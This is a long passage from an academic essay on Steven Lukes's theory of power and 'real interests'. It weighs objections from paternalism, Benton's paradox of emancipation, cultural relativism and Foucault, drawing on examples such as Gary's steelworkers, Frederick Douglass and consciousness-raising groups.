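By 2005 Lukes was readier to concede that somebody other than B makes the judgement. He distinguishes three possible objections to the Marxist talk of real interests. He accepts the first two, that it focused exclusively on class and that Marxist thinkers and party secretaries were dogmatic in telling others what their interests were. He rejects the third, which is to anyone's taking a view "external to those allegedly subject" to power, arguing that "the very idea of power's third dimension requires an external standpoint" (p. 146).

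The argument is sound as far as it goes. If B's present wants were the only measure of B's good, then whatever A got B to want would be good for B. A servant whose employers had taught her to want nothing but service would be doing well for as long as they let her serve. Shaping people's wants could harm them only if it left them dissatisfied. Anyone who thinks it can also harm people who are satisfied therefore needs some other measure of their good.

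Some opponents of paternalism also need a standard external to a person's own wants. Imagine a man who is delighted to have his wife make every decision for him. Someone who says this arrangement wrongs him, because adults ought to run their own lives, is appealing to something other than what he wants. Lukes did the same when he considered giving B a real interest in autonomy. A critic can avoid all external standards only by not objecting to the arrangement, or at least not on the husband's behalf.

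But the argument shows only that a radical needs an outside standard, not that any radical has a good one. Polsby could have accepted every step and concluded that social scientists should stop talking about the third dimension. Lukes also too readily treats a judgement distinct from B's present wants as a view external to B. B's present wants can conflict with B's own longer-term aims, with what B wanted before A intervened, or with what B later says about the episode. A steelworker who wants above all to see his children grow up, and who thinks the smoke harmless, is mistaken by his own standard, even if other people notice the mistake first.

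### Diagnosis and licence

Because "interests" is an evaluative word for Lukes, a claim about B's interests is never entirely neutral. If cleaner air is good for the steelworker, that is a reason to clean the air, but it doesn't follow that anyone has the right to impose it on him. Lukes mentions Christians who refuse life-saving treatment. In many countries, the law forbids doctors to force such treatment on a competent adult, even if they are right that it would keep him alive.

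Gilabert gives this separation a theoretical basis. Claims about real interests are *prudential* claims about what is good for a person. *Moral* claims concern how people may treat one another, and they take priority when the two conflict. People capable of reasoning have a moral right to help set the terms on which they live, and others may not treat them as "passive receptacles of aid". A critic can therefore hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and still deny that anyone may force those things on them. Gilabert adds that believing in objective interests can make critics humbler, since it implies that they too may be wrong about what those interests are.

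This answers the charge that a belief in real interests logically commits one to coercion. Frank Cunningham, whom McCoy quotes, made the same point in 1975. He accepted that totalitarians have used talk of objective interests to justify themselves, but argued that it doesn't follow that every account of such interests must be useful to them. Gilabert goes further and denies that the belief even *tends* towards paternalism. That is a claim about how people behave, so it would need historical evidence. Party officials could have read that moral claims take priority and still coerced people.

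The protection can also fail if a government promises to respect people's self-determination but takes this to mean what they would decide if they were free of bad influences. The government can then override every actual refusal and claim to be respecting self-determination, which brings back the impersonation that Berlin described. A diagnosis of B's interests stays separate from a licence to override B only if the imagined, freer B helps to establish what is good for B while the actual B keeps the right to refuse, even when mistaken. Lukes's 1974 safeguard does not clearly make this division, because he relies on the freer B for both.

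Berlin's worry also becomes more pressing as the test becomes more demanding. An abstract of *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* notes that when people have adapted to bad conditions, theorists sometimes set stricter requirements for which desires count towards well-being. This makes policies based on the theory more likely to override what people actually want. A government may be able to discount nearly all of its citizens' wants if the only ones that count are those of people free from all domination, but perhaps only a few if all well-informed wants count.

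A claim about the third dimension of power is first of all an accusation against A, so acting on it need not mean acting on B, as I have assumed so far. Hayward and Lukes both want the study of power to help in criticising domination, and Lukes says that part of the point of locating power is to assign responsibility. He adds that liberals will want institutions that limit how far the powerful can distort people's perceptions of their interests. In Gary, that might mean making U.S. Steel publish what its chimneys emitted. Such a rule coerces the company but leaves the steelworker free to go on preferring the smoke. However, a government that forbids a church to teach obedience not only restrains the priests but also overrides the parishioners who want to hear them, so the charge of paternalism returns.

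### What democratic citizens owe each other

Telling a fellow citizen that he doesn't know his own interests is awkward even when nobody proposes to coerce anyone. People committed to democracy expect to answer their opponents' reasons, and claiming that opponents misunderstand their own interests can become a way to avoid doing so. McCoy asks what someone would have to show to make such a charge in a society whose members respect each other's reasonable differences about how to live.

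The answer depends on the kind of mistake. In what McCoy calls *deep* false consciousness, people are wrong about what is good for them, and so pursue the wrong ends. In *shallow* false consciousness, they are wrong about how to get what they want. *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter's reconstruction of Marx's concept of ideology, likewise treats mistakes about a person's intrinsic interests as only one of two kinds. McCoy illustrates the distinction with two cases from a later article by Lukes. Working-class Americans who vote on abortion rather than economic policy are not deluded merely because an observer would put their wages first. But a man who lives on Social Security and Medicare, the American public pension and health programmes for older people, and supports policies that would endanger them may be undermining something he wants to keep.

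A charge of deep false consciousness needs an account of interests that is defensible to people who disagree about how to live and determinate enough to identify which political views are mistaken. McCoy argues that meeting one of these requirements makes it harder to meet the other. Lukács gave a determinate account, on which workers had an interest in the victory of their class, but he left out everything else they might care about. Denise Meyerson, a later defender of false consciousness, relied instead on psychological findings about living well, for instance that an obsessive pursuit of wealth tends to make people miserable. Many citizens could accept such findings, but they couldn't work out from them how to vote. McCoy concludes that the deep charge is of little use in a democracy, except perhaps under "extreme domination".

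The shallow charge needs no theory of the good life, but it needs evidence that people's political preferences conflict with their own aims. Researchers can interview people at length about their reasons, as Katherine Walsh did with rural voters in Wisconsin. They can also give some people relevant facts and see whether their preferences change, or compare well-informed and badly informed members of the same group. McCoy acknowledges that each method has weaknesses. New facts about prisons may simply draw attention to one side of the issue, and well-informed voters differ from others in ways besides what they know. Findings are more credible when several methods produce the same result, and they support claims about tendencies in a population better than claims about any one person.

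This burden of proof seems sensible to me, but the shallow charge depends on the observer's judgement a little more than McCoy suggests, because somebody still has to decide which of a person's wants are aims and which are only means. The man on Medicare may think public spending is wrong in principle and be willing to lose out when it is cut, in which case he has made no mistake. One can ask him, but people don't always have settled priorities.

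The requirement on the deep charge, however, is probably too strict for ordinary argument. Democracies survive preachers who tell whole cities that they are living for the wrong things. A listener who is free to answer back or walk away loses very little. The requirement should be stricter when the speaker wants a law, and strictest when the speaker wants to discount people's votes.

McCoy expects extreme domination to be rare in modern democracies. But many of the cases that drew Lukes to the subject involve people who had no vote and little chance of leaving, such as the Untouchables before universal suffrage and the Victorian wives whom Mill described. Even a thin account of interests may be enough to condemn their situation. The objection that their recorded choices should be respected is also weaker, because they were allowed so few. But they were poorly placed to reject a mistaken diagnosis,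 or to stop anyone who wanted to act on it.

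## Benton's paradox of emancipation

A critic may be right about what is good for people, and have no intention of forcing it on them, and still be unable to explain how they could become free. Benton began his 1981 article with this problem, which he found in socialist politics as well as in Lukes. Socialists wanted the working class to free itself, but they also held that capitalism distorted what workers thought. If socialists respect the workers' autonomy, Benton argued, nothing will change. But, in words that melonsea quotes in *A Critical Review on Power*, a student essay, "if emancipation is to be brought about, it cannot be self-emancipation". Benton called this the *paradox of emancipation*. It depends on five premises:

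1. Emancipation has to be the work of the oppressed themselves.
2. Their present outlook is a product of their oppression.
3. As long as they keep that outlook, they will not try to free themselves.
4. Either they keep it, or outsiders change it.
5. If outsiders change it, the result is not self-emancipation.

If all five are true, nobody can emancipate the oppressed, including the oppressed.

The problem remains even when nobody behaves paternalistically. Suppose a union organiser comes to Gary, gives the steelworker accurate figures about the smoke, argues with him honestly and convinces him. If he would never have objected to the smoke without her, he has not emancipated himself, according to the fifth premise.

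### Why the oppressed should free themselves

The demand for self-emancipation is much older than the debate about power. In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Roberts (2024) finds it in the rules that Marx drafted for the International Workingmen's Association in 1864, which state that the working classes must conquer their own emancipation. Frederick Douglass and other Black abolitionists took Byron's line "Who would be free themselves must strike the blow" as their motto. In apartheid South Africa, Steve Biko wrote that Black people needed no "go-between" in their struggle.

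As Roberts points out, anyone who believes that the oppressed can free themselves has to explain why they haven't. One explanation is that they choose to submit. The abolitionist Henry Highland Garnet came close to this when he told enslaved Americans that voluntary submission was a grave sin. A kinder explanation is that somebody has misled them. In 1832 the English radical William Benbow blamed the people's condition on "want of knowledge of their own worth and power", an ignorance the ruling classes encouraged. The first two premises are therefore historically linked, since reformers used the second to explain why the first had not yet come true. Biko, who held both, rejected go-betweens and called the mind of the oppressed the oppressor's most potent weapon.

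A radical could escape the paradox by giving up the first premise, the demand for self-emancipation, since outsiders have sometimes freed people. Britain's Parliament, for example, passed a law in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire. But the enslaved already wanted freedom, as the Jamaican revolt of 1831 had shown, so others could help them without changing their outlook. The paradox concerns people who do not want to be free, and the demand for self-emancipation protects them against acquiring new masters. Benton saw the same danger in handing the decision to a collective body, which might distort its members' view of their interests as badly as the old power had.

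### Lukács and Gramsci

In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), Lukács used the term *imputed* class consciousness for what workers would think if they could grasp their situation as a whole. A theorist infers these thoughts from the workers' situation, and they are neither the sum nor the average of what workers actually think. The idea resembles Lukes's test, except that Lukes wants evidence about the people themselves.

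Somebody then has to bring the workers' actual thoughts closer to the imputed ones. Lenin had argued in 1902 that workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unionism, and that socialist ideas had to reach them from outside. Lukács likewise thought class consciousness had to begin developing before workers could expect to take power, so, according to *Lukács & Organizing Class Consciousness*, they could not leave its development to evolution. He gave the task to the Communist Party.

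Lukács could reply that the party embodies the workers' own class consciousness in organised form, so it is not an outsider. This denies the fourth premise, but only by redefining who counts as the working class. In 1921, workers in Petrograd went on strike and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base demanded new elections to the soviets, the workers' councils. The Bolsheviks suppressed both movements in the name of the working class. On Lukács's account, the strikers could not settle the dispute by saying what they wanted, since their actual opinions did not define their class consciousness.

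Gramsci's account leaves workers more to contribute. He attributed the two conceptions of the world that a subordinate group may hold to the worker's "contradictory consciousness". One part of this consciousness is implicit in what the worker does and unites him with the people he works with. The other part is what he puts into words, which he has inherited from the past and absorbed uncritically. The conflict between them can leave him unable to act. But an intellectual who wants to help him can begin by making him more critical of what he already thinks and does, and does not have to bring him an entirely new way of thinking.

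How much criticism he needs depends on what his consent consists of. In the introduction to the second edition (pp. 7–9), Lukes distinguishes two readings of Gramsci on consent. Joseph Femia takes consent to be a state of mind, which can range from complete acceptance of the dominant values to an "uneasy feeling" that an unjust society is the only workable kind. Adam Przeworski takes it to be a way of acting. On his reading, wage-earners consent to capitalism when they act as if they could improve their material conditions within it, and they will stop consenting if the bargain becomes bad enough. Przeworski argues that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale".

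If Przeworski is right, the second premise is false and there is no paradox, because workers who accept capitalism have made a reasonable judgement of their prospects. This is too optimistic as a general claim, since whole societies have believed for centuries that women were unfit to govern themselves. But Femia's reading can also resolve the paradox for many people, because someone who already thinks society is unjust needs only some reason to believe that another arrangement would work.

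Roberts concludes from this history that the tradition running from Lukács to the Frankfurt School, which treats ideology as false consciousness, is dead. He finds more use in the tradition that runs from Gramsci through the French Marxist Louis Althusser, which studies how institutions and everyday practices shape what people do. He also thinks critics have had to keep refuting the theory of false consciousness because they offered no other way to understand self-emancipation. The lack of an alternative may explain why so many readers of Lukes have found the theory hard to give up.

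### How the paradox reaches Lukes

In 1974 Lukes said that B must identify his own interests, and do so under relative autonomy. He did not say that the oppressed must free themselves, which is the first premise, but his requirement has much the same effect. The third dimension of power supplies the second premise. B cannot recognise his real interests until he is freer of A, and has no reason to seek that freedom until he recognises them. *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) quotes the philosopher David West's conclusion that Lukes's analysis "does not escape the paradox of emancipation".

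Lukes has a partial defence, because he was explaining how to detect power, which does not require knowing how to end it. But his best evidence comes from periods when power has relaxed. The Czech authorities loosened their own controls, and the state introduced elections for Somjee's villagers. Ambedkar's followers did act for themselves, but they already had grievances. None of these examples shows people who sincerely accepted their position and then came to reject it without help.

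In an essay, melonsea argues that Lukes should have been more paternalist. On this view, if interests are objective, the observer ought to judge them, and Lukes caused his own difficulties by leaving the judgment to B. The argument is consistent, but it accepts the conclusion that Benton thought unacceptable to socialists. It also assumes that an interest can be objective only if someone else judges it. Lung disease is an objective condition, but the man who has it may be the first to notice that he can't climb the stairs.

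### Power without interests

Benton's own response to the paradox began by separating power from interests. He instead defined power as the capacity to achieve one's objectives with one's capabilities and resources, if necessary against other people's opposition. A sociologist could then find out whether U.S. Steel was powerful by asking what the company was able to bring about in Gary, without deciding whether this was good for the steelworker.

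He returned to the subject in a 1982 paper, "Realism, Power and Objective Interests". In the philosophy of science, realism includes the view that things have powers because of how they are made up, even when those powers are not being exercised. Gunpowder sitting in a barrel has the power to explode, even if it never does. A realist can likewise say that U.S. Steel had the power to close its mills, even if it never threatened to, and can explain that power by the company's ownership and the city's dependence on its wages.

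This removes the paradox from the definition of power. An observer no longer has to know B's real interests better than B does to say that A has power over B. Socialists can still tell workers what they think is good for them, but they do so as participants in a political argument, and the workers can reject what they hear. The political problem remains, however, because if oppression has formed the workers' outlook, it has also formed how they respond to the socialists' arguments.

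The definition is also weak when A has shaped B's objectives. If the servant's employers have brought her up to want what they want, they will achieve their objectives without opposition from her. Benton could count their ability to form her wants as one of their capabilities. But to say they have wronged her by using it, he would need to bring back a claim about her interests, or about how people may treat one another.

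Knights and Willmott (1982) responded to Benton in the same journal with *Power, values and relations*. In their later work on power, they argued that people try to distance themselves from their own powerlessness to protect their sense of who they are, and that this can help keep unequal relations going. A steelworker might take pride in putting up with smoke that would drive softer men away. Enduring the smoke would then be his own objective, which nobody at U.S. Steel had given him, but it would still help the company. If this is right, objectives are no more neutral a starting point than wants.

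West proposed instead that A exercises power over B by intruding on the practices through which B forms his interests. B still identifies his own interests, and the observer judges only whether somebody has interfered. An outsider could then help by ending the interference, without telling B what to think. But the observer would again need a rule for telling interference from acceptable influence, and Lukes's own test lacks one too.

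### Criticism from within

The paradox is strongest if oppression has produced people's whole outlook. If it has produced only part, they can reason from the rest, and a critic can start there too. The second premise is then false in its strong form. The fourth is also weaker, because people may notice a conflict among their own beliefs before an outsider points it out.

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of an Appalachian coal valley, John Gaventa applied Lukes's theory to miners who stayed loyal to a corrupt union leadership and opposed the reformers who might have helped them. As melonsea recounts, Gaventa attributed their loyalty to a sense of powerlessness, which the leaders reinforced by controlling information. But the miners also knew a good deal about what happened to people who defied the union, and it was safer to go along with it. If somebody made it less dangerous to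 vote for a reformer, men who thought this way might do so for reasons they already had, without needing new values.

Douglass's life is evidence against the fifth premise. When he was a boy in Baltimore, his enslaver's wife began to teach him the alphabet. Her husband stopped the lessons, saying that reading would make the boy unfit to be a slave. Douglass later wrote that this outburst showed him the way to freedom, and he got white boys in the street to go on teaching him. Other people taught him his letters, and his enslaver even supplied the argument for learning them. But Douglass drew the conclusion himself and escaped at about twenty, with help. This was still self-emancipation, even though other people contributed to it. Likewise, the organiser in Gary can give figures to the steelworker without doing his thinking for him.

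This leaves open which part of a person's outlook to build on. Suppose the servant believes that she is unfit to run her own life, but also resents it when her employer shouts at her. A radical encourages the resentment and treats the belief as something her employer instilled in her, while a priest encourages her humility and treats the resentment as a temptation. Each begins with something she already thinks or feels, and if either succeeds she will probably be grateful, so her approval afterwards cannot show whether she was freed or manipulated.

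### Help from equals

People can change one another's outlook, a possibility missing from the fourth premise, which allows only that people keep their outlook or that outsiders change it. In the late 1960s, women's liberation groups in the United States began practising what they called *consciousness-raising*. A small group of women would take a question about work, marriage or childhood, and each would answer it from her own life. Many discovered that most of the group shared what they had thought was a private failing.

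A group like this can learn something even if no member starts with a better understanding than the others. A woman exhausted by housework who knows only her own case may reasonably conclude that she is bad at it. When nine other women in her position describe the same exhaustion, they give her evidence against that explanation. Biko rejected a go-between for a similar reason. He and other Black students set up their own organisation after concluding that they could not develop their own politics inside one led by white liberals.

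Equality within the group is partly a matter of degree. Somebody has to call the first meeting and choose the question, and she has usually read or heard something the others have not. Jo Freeman, who had taken part in the movement, argued in the early 1970s that groups without formal leaders tend to acquire informal ones, who are harder to hold to account. This is a version of Benton's worry about collective bodies, though a woman can leave her group much more easily than a citizen can leave a state.

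A more serious limit is that consciousness-raising works by bringing out discomfort that people already have. Ten women who were sincerely content with their husbands' authority could meet every week and simply confirm one another's opinion. The method therefore solves the paradox for people who are isolated or ashamed, but does much less for people who have no discomfort to share. The isolated and ashamed may well be the majority of those whom observers have taken to be content.

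### An interest in emancipation

Some critical theorists have argued that everybody has an interest in becoming free, whatever their upbringing has taught them. If so, the third premise is false. People may try to free themselves even while their outlook remains distorted, because something in them resists it. Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School, relied on what *Is there an emancipatory interest?* describes as an ineradicable human tendency to revolt against domination. But Honneth, who wrote that paper, points out that Horkheimer gave no detailed argument for this.

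Jürgen Habermas tried to supply one in *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968). Therborn's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the three interests that Habermas thought guide human knowledge: technical, practical and emancipatory. Roughly, people need to control nature to live, which gives rise to natural science, and they need to understand one another, which gives rise to the humanities. Habermas argued that they also have an interest in freeing themselves from constraints they have not recognised, and that this gives rise to critical social science. An article in The New York Review of Books adds that, for Habermas, repression causes "unequivocally identifiable suffering", which both prompts such a science and justifies it.

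His model was psychoanalysis, which is attractive as an answer to Benton. The analyst is an outsider who suggests an interpretation, but the treatment succeeds only if patients come to recognise the interpretation as true of themselves and use it to change how they live. The outsider's help then becomes part of their self-emancipation. However, patients normally go to an analyst because they are suffering and want help, whereas the contented servant has not asked for any.

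Honneth instead criticises the model for leading Habermas to picture humanity as one large subject, struggling with its own self-deceptions as a patient struggles with his. This picture leaves out that some groups dominate others and often have good reason to prefer that nobody understands how they do it. Honneth also reports the common criticism that social theorists have no agreed standard of healthy development comparable to the analyst's, and seem to claim a certainty that nobody can have about their own time.

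Honneth nevertheless thinks there is an emancipatory interest, and looks for it in conflicts between groups. He keeps Habermas's idea that critics should start from norms a society already accepts and show where it fails to live up to them. A group disadvantaged by the usual interpretation of a shared norm has a practical reason to ask whether other interpretations are possible. For example, women in a country that proclaimed all citizens equal could ask why they had no vote. Such an interest is more plausible than one belonging to the whole species, and it explains why the oppressed might want critical knowledge before any theorist offers it.

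But a group in open conflict already has a grievance, and the third dimension of power is supposed to prevent grievances from forming. To cover contented people, Honneth would have to say that they too have this interest and will act on it under some conditions. Unless he can specify those conditions, no amount of contentment could count against his claim. Polsby made the same complaint about class interests. The long history of slave revolts is good evidence that the people who rebelled had this interest, and probably that many others who did not dare to rebel had it too, but it is much weaker evidence about a servant who has had chances to leave and has never wanted to.

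## The charge that real interests are relative to values, cultures or power

Anyone who says that a contented servant has an interest in her own freedom is applying a standard the servant may not share. A relativist will ask why it should apply to her. Perhaps it expresses only the observer's moral outlook or the habits of the observer's culture. Or perhaps power has shaped both the observer and the servant, so that neither can judge freely. These doubts might rule out every standard of real interests, or they might show only that no single standard is final. A radical theorist can accept the second conclusion.

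### Power as an essentially contested concept

The argument from values starts from a premise Lukes accepts, that every finding of power includes a value judgement about somebody's interests. He also concludes that comparisons of people's overall power "can never avoid value judgments" (p. 81). Most people, for example, would say that a judge who can pass a death sentence has more power than one who can't, even if the second has a wider choice of lesser sentences, because they think death matters more.

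He takes the term "essentially contested" from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who introduced it in the 1950s for concepts such as democracy and art. Gallie compared disputes about these concepts to a championship with no final match and no referee, in which each team plays in its own style and its supporters try to persuade everyone that its style is best. He thought such disputes were genuine because each side has respectable arguments and evidence, even though no argument settles them.

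Power fits this account awkwardly. Gallie had in mind words that credit something with a valued achievement, such as "democratic", but saying that U.S. Steel had power over Gary is closer to an accusation. In 1976 K. I. Macdonald questioned whether power is essentially contested at all. But Lukes needs only part of Gallie's idea, namely that people keep disagreeing about where power lies because they disagree about what matters.

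Political theorists disagree about whether benefiting by luck can count as power. Suppose Gary's officials did nothing about the smoke for reasons of their own, and U.S. Steel benefited without doing or intending anything. Some, including Brian Barry and Keith Dowding, would call the company lucky rather than powerful. Lukes answers that such cases can be among the most effective forms of power (p. 110). The two sides differ partly over responsibility, because Lukes counts among the powerful those who could have prevented a harm and didn't. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) treats the dispute as a question of method, namely whether power can be a purely analytical concept.

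Lukes describes his view of power as both essentially contested and superior to the alternatives (second edition, p. 14). He acknowledges in 2005 that many critics have found these claims incompatible. If no argument can end the dispute, "superior" may mean only that Lukes prefers his own view. Even John Gray, whom Lukes lists among the advocates of essential contestedness, warned that a strong version of the idea leads to a scepticism that is probably self-defeating.

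However, a view can be better than particular rivals without being final. Lukes compares his concept with that of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who defined power as the capacity to make people carry out binding obligations in pursuit of collective goals. On this definition, someone who gets his way by threats that nobody regards as legitimate is not exercising power. Lukes objects that Parsons's definition obscures coercion, whereas his own vocabulary can describe both coercion and the cooperation that interested Parsons, which Lukes calls "influence" (pp. 34–35). A follower of Parsons could check this claim without sharing Lukes's politics.

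Arguments of this kind can show that one concept lets researchers describe more than another, but not how much a wage matters compared with healthy lungs. Lukes's claim to superiority is therefore much stronger for his concept of power than for any particular judgement of interests made with it. He doesn't seem to have wanted more. In a note he rejects John Rawls's apparent belief that there is ultimately one rational conception of justice, and adds that justice is as contested as power.

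Haugaard (2010), in *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, thinks Lukes should have gone further. Ludwig Wittgenstein used "family resemblance" for things such as games, which overlap in various ways but have no single feature in common. If power is like this, Parsons and Lukes may have been using different concepts for different purposes. Haugaard denies that this makes every use of the word acceptable, because people still have to justify each use by its usefulness. But they also have to say what it is useful for, and people with different values will want to find out different things.

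The argument from values therefore refutes the claim that one standard of interests is final, but it doesn't refute the standards themselves. People who disagree about a concept are not all equally right, and a judgement that depends on values can still be wrong about the facts. For example, if the smoke in Gary had been harmless steam, anyone who judged it bad for the steelworker's lungs would have been wrong, whatever their values.

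People with different values still agree about some cases. Lukes says that nobody now seriously doubts that slavery, serfdom, apartheid and caste subordination are forms of domination (pp. 112–13). He explains that this is partly because they are openly coercive. He is much less sure about women who diet to meet a standard of beauty, though their case is closer to those for which he needed the third dimension of power. Agreement is easiest to find where an observer could identify domination without a theory of real interests.

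### Standards that differ between cultures

People who disagree about power within one society may still share enough to argue about it, but a cultural relativist doubts that people from different societies do. Philosophy Now's *Moral Relativism by Steven Lukes*, a review of his 2008 book, separates relativism about beliefs and logic from relativism about morality. Both bear on real interests, because an observer needs a standard of good reasoning to say that power has distorted someone's reasoning, and a standard of a good life to say that it has damaged someone's life.

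Lukes has long opposed relativism about reasoning. In an essay quoted by the Substack writer michaelgheller, he lists thinkers who were tempted by it in varying degrees, among them the sociologist Karl Mannheim, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In the 2005 edition he asks whether there is, in the philosopher P. F. Strawson's words, "a massive central core" of human thinking "which has no history" (p. 116). He doesn't argue there that such a core exists, but he writes as if it does, counting self-deception, wishful thinking and mistakes about statistics as failures of reason in any culture.

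He had argued for this in a 1967 essay on rationality. Any group that has a language, he reasoned, must distinguish true statements from false ones and recognise that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Otherwise outsiders could not work out what its members believed. Translators usually begin with remarks about ordinary things such as rain or cattle, and assume that people mostly say "it is raining" when it is. Without some such agreement, nobody could find out that the group also held strange beliefs about witches. Extreme relativists therefore undermine their own evidence, which consists of reports of what people in other cultures think.

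This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish much. It suggests that an Indian villager and an American steelworker could both come to see that smoke damages lungs, but it doesn't settle whether a longer life is worth more than obeying one's elders.

Relativism about the good life threatens Lukes more, because his test gives special authority to autonomous choices. The sociologist Richard Sennett argues that shame about depending on others belongs to a liberal tradition that includes Locke, Kant and Mill. Lukes reports Sennett's view that dependence can have its own dignity (pp. 84–85). Benton asks why autonomous choices should be the ones that count. If Sennett is right, that question is harder to answer in the case of a servant whose culture honours loyal service.

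Lukes does not regard every form of dependence or cultural influence as domination. He quotes Charles Taylor's example of people who like the foods they ate as children, and Taylor's warning that the word "domination" would become useless if it covered such cases. Taylor suggests reserving it for influences that work against a person's desires, purposes or interests. This is sensible, but a relativist will still ask by whose standard loyal service works against the servant's interests.

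A better reply is that people within a culture disagree about its values. According to Blackwell's synopsis of *Liberals and Cannibals*, a 2003 collection, Lukes argues that relativism is incoherent when it relies on clearly distinct cultural and moral communities. A relativist who says that villagers should be judged by their own culture's standards has to say whose version of the culture counts. Elders may praise deference while daughters-in-law complain about it in private. Lukes cites Martha Nussbaum's account of women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped approving of traditions of deference they had once thought good (p. 146). The women could be mistaken, but appealing to their culture's beliefs wouldn't settle whether they were.

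Lukes also argues against people who defend cultures from outside judgement out of respect. They usually think it is bad for people when others despise or ignore their identity. This is a claim about what is good for human beings in any culture, and Lukes argues that it presupposes "real or objective interests" (p. 121). A relativist can avoid the inconsistency by giving up the claim, but then has no general objection to outsiders who treat other cultures with contempt.

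Lukes returned to the subject in *The Diversity of Morals* (2025). The publisher introduces the book by asking whether there is one morality, as many philosophers assume, or the many moralities that anthropologists study (reproduced in Progressive Geographies, *Steven Lukes, The Diversity of Morals, Princeton University Press, 2025*, 2026). Badger's review, *The Diversity of Morals by Steven Lukes*, describes how Lukes contrasts two eighteenth-century thinkers. David Hume thought that nature gives all human beings a capacity for compassion. Johann Gottfried Herder thought that people find meaning in the "thick" stories of their own cultures, and that any feeling for humanity in general is "thin" by comparison.

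According to Badger, Lukes thinks people need something like Hume's thin morality because they eventually have to deal with people whose stories differ from their own. Lukes follows Karl Jaspers in tracing this morality to the Axial Age, roughly 800 to 200 BCE, when thinkers in India, China and Greece are supposed to have moved from tribal loyalties towards an idea of common humanity. If this history is right, universal morality is not simply a product of modern Western liberalism. Badger is not wholly convinced. He objects that the Axial Age has no definite length, notes that believers in universal truths have often fought one another since, and concludes that Lukes does not reconcile Hume with Herder.

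The book's history would help a theory of real interests only a little, even if it were beyond dispute, because the thin morality is mainly about whose interests count. Someone who accepts that an Untouchable is as fully human as a Brahmin has a reason to care what is good for the Untouchable, but still has to find out what that is. Herder would look for much of the answer in the traditions the man lives by, but those traditions include caste. Badger remarks that life inside a thick culture can be comforting, "especially for those with power in it".

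Differences between cultures make it hard to believe in one detailed picture of the good life. They count much less against thin standards, such as the claim that hunger and disease are bad for people, or against the universal values that, according to a Library Journal review reprinted by Powell's, Lukes defends in *Moral Relativism*. Even a complete relativist can make the charge of shallow false consciousness, which judges people only by their own aims. But a relativist cannot criticise a culture's ends from outside, so a radical who accepted relativism could not criticise the ends of a servant whose culture really did agree on the value of service.

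### Foucault and the person who judges

The French philosopher Michel Foucault changed how many scholars thought about power with his books of the 1970s on prisons and sexuality. He argued that power produces things, including people of a certain kind, as well as forbidding things. In his account, schools, clinics and prisons train bodies, set standards of what is normal, and teach people to apply those standards to themselves. His best-known example is the Panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so learn to watch themselves. The philosopher Sandra Bartky saw something similar in a woman who checks her make-up half a dozen times a day.

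Foucault's objection goes further than Bradshaw's worry about a B left without any influences, because if Foucault is right, there was never an independent B. Even without U.S. Steel, the steelworker's school, church and doctor would have helped to shape how he judged the smoke. Foucault wrote that the network of power leaves "no spaces of primal liberty", and that every society has its own "regime of truth", which determines what its members accept as true. The observer who works out what the steelworker would choose also belongs to such a regime.

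Clarissa Hayward applied this idea to two schools in Connecticut in *De-Facing Power* (2000), which Lukes discusses at length (pp. 103–106). North End served a poor and largely black neighbourhood. Its teachers insisted on obedience and punished pupils for breaking rules, partly because obedience gave the children some protection from the dangers of the street. At Fair View, in a rich white suburb, pupils helped to make the rules and learned to direct their own conduct. Hayward argued that Fair View's unquestioned ideas about learning and good character limited its pupils as firmly as North End's rules limited theirs, even though most observers would say that Fair View's pupils were freer. She also argued that Fair View punished pupils who overstepped these limits at least as severely as North End did.

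Hayward rejected any attempt to separate free action from action shaped by other people. She argued that drawing such a line treats part of social life as natural or freely chosen, and so protects it from criticism. This is a serious objection to relative autonomy, because an observer who takes Fair View as a model of free choice will not ask how it taught its pupils what to want.

Lukes replies that a norm can both restrict and free people. Fair View's norms encouraged children to criticise rules and confront authority, and he thinks Hayward overlooks the many freedoms that came with the children's social position. He also points out that she calls people's wants and values the effect of social action only "in significant part". If other people form us only in part, some of us may be freer than others. In a note, Lukes quotes her saying that she departs from Foucault by using democratic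 norms to criticise particular relations of power. So she too needs a standard, although hers applies to the relations between people rather than to what each person would choose.

On the strong view, power wholly forms the person who judges. Lukes's main objection is that this makes resistance to domination unintelligible (p. 123). If power had fully shaped prisoners to accept their domination, they would have no reason to riot. Foucault wrote in 1976 that "where there is power, there is resistance", but Lukes agrees with the feminist philosopher Amy Allen that this only asserts that resistance must exist. Allen points out that Foucault's histories from this period describe those who dominate but not how prisoners, patients or schoolchildren fought back.

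But "unintelligible" is too strong, because people can acquire from one form of power the means to resist another. Susan Bordo, whom Lukes quotes, describes a woman who takes up weight training to achieve a fashionable figure and finds that her new muscles give her the confidence to assert herself at work (p. 100). The strong view can explain her resistance without supposing that power left some part of her untouched. But if power produced both her old compliance and her new assertiveness, a Foucauldian has more trouble saying why the assertiveness is better, and the strong view doesn't explain why anyone should side with people who resist.

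Lukes also thinks Foucault gave up the strong claim. In 1982 Foucault wrote that power is exercised "only over free subjects". In an interview from the last year of his life, he said that people form themselves actively, using patterns their culture proposes, suggests or imposes. He now distinguished ordinary "games" of power, in which people try to influence one another, from states of domination, in which the relation has become fixed and one side has very little freedom. He wanted people to play the games with as little domination as possible. Lukes comments that this later view amounts to some "elementary sociological commonplaces" about how people grow up in societies (p. 97).

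These passages are good evidence that Foucault did not hold the strong view at the end, but they don't prove that he changed his mind. The remark about resistance dates from 1976, and Lukes's notes include an earlier interview in which Foucault said that something in groups and individuals escapes relations of power. He may have been clarifying what he had always meant, and he admitted that he was not sure he had spoken clearly. Even if he did drop the view that power forms every judgement completely, that would not make it false, and someone else could still hold it.

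Someone who claims that power forms all judgements would have to explain how anyone came to know this, since power would also have formed that judgement. The claim also confuses where an ability comes from with what it can do. Foucault mentions Bentham's idea of using a school like the Panopticon to raise children to believe that two and two do not make four. The same school could teach them correct arithmetic. Its discipline would have formed their minds in either case, but those who learned correct arithmetic could later check the school's accounts and catch the headmaster stealing.

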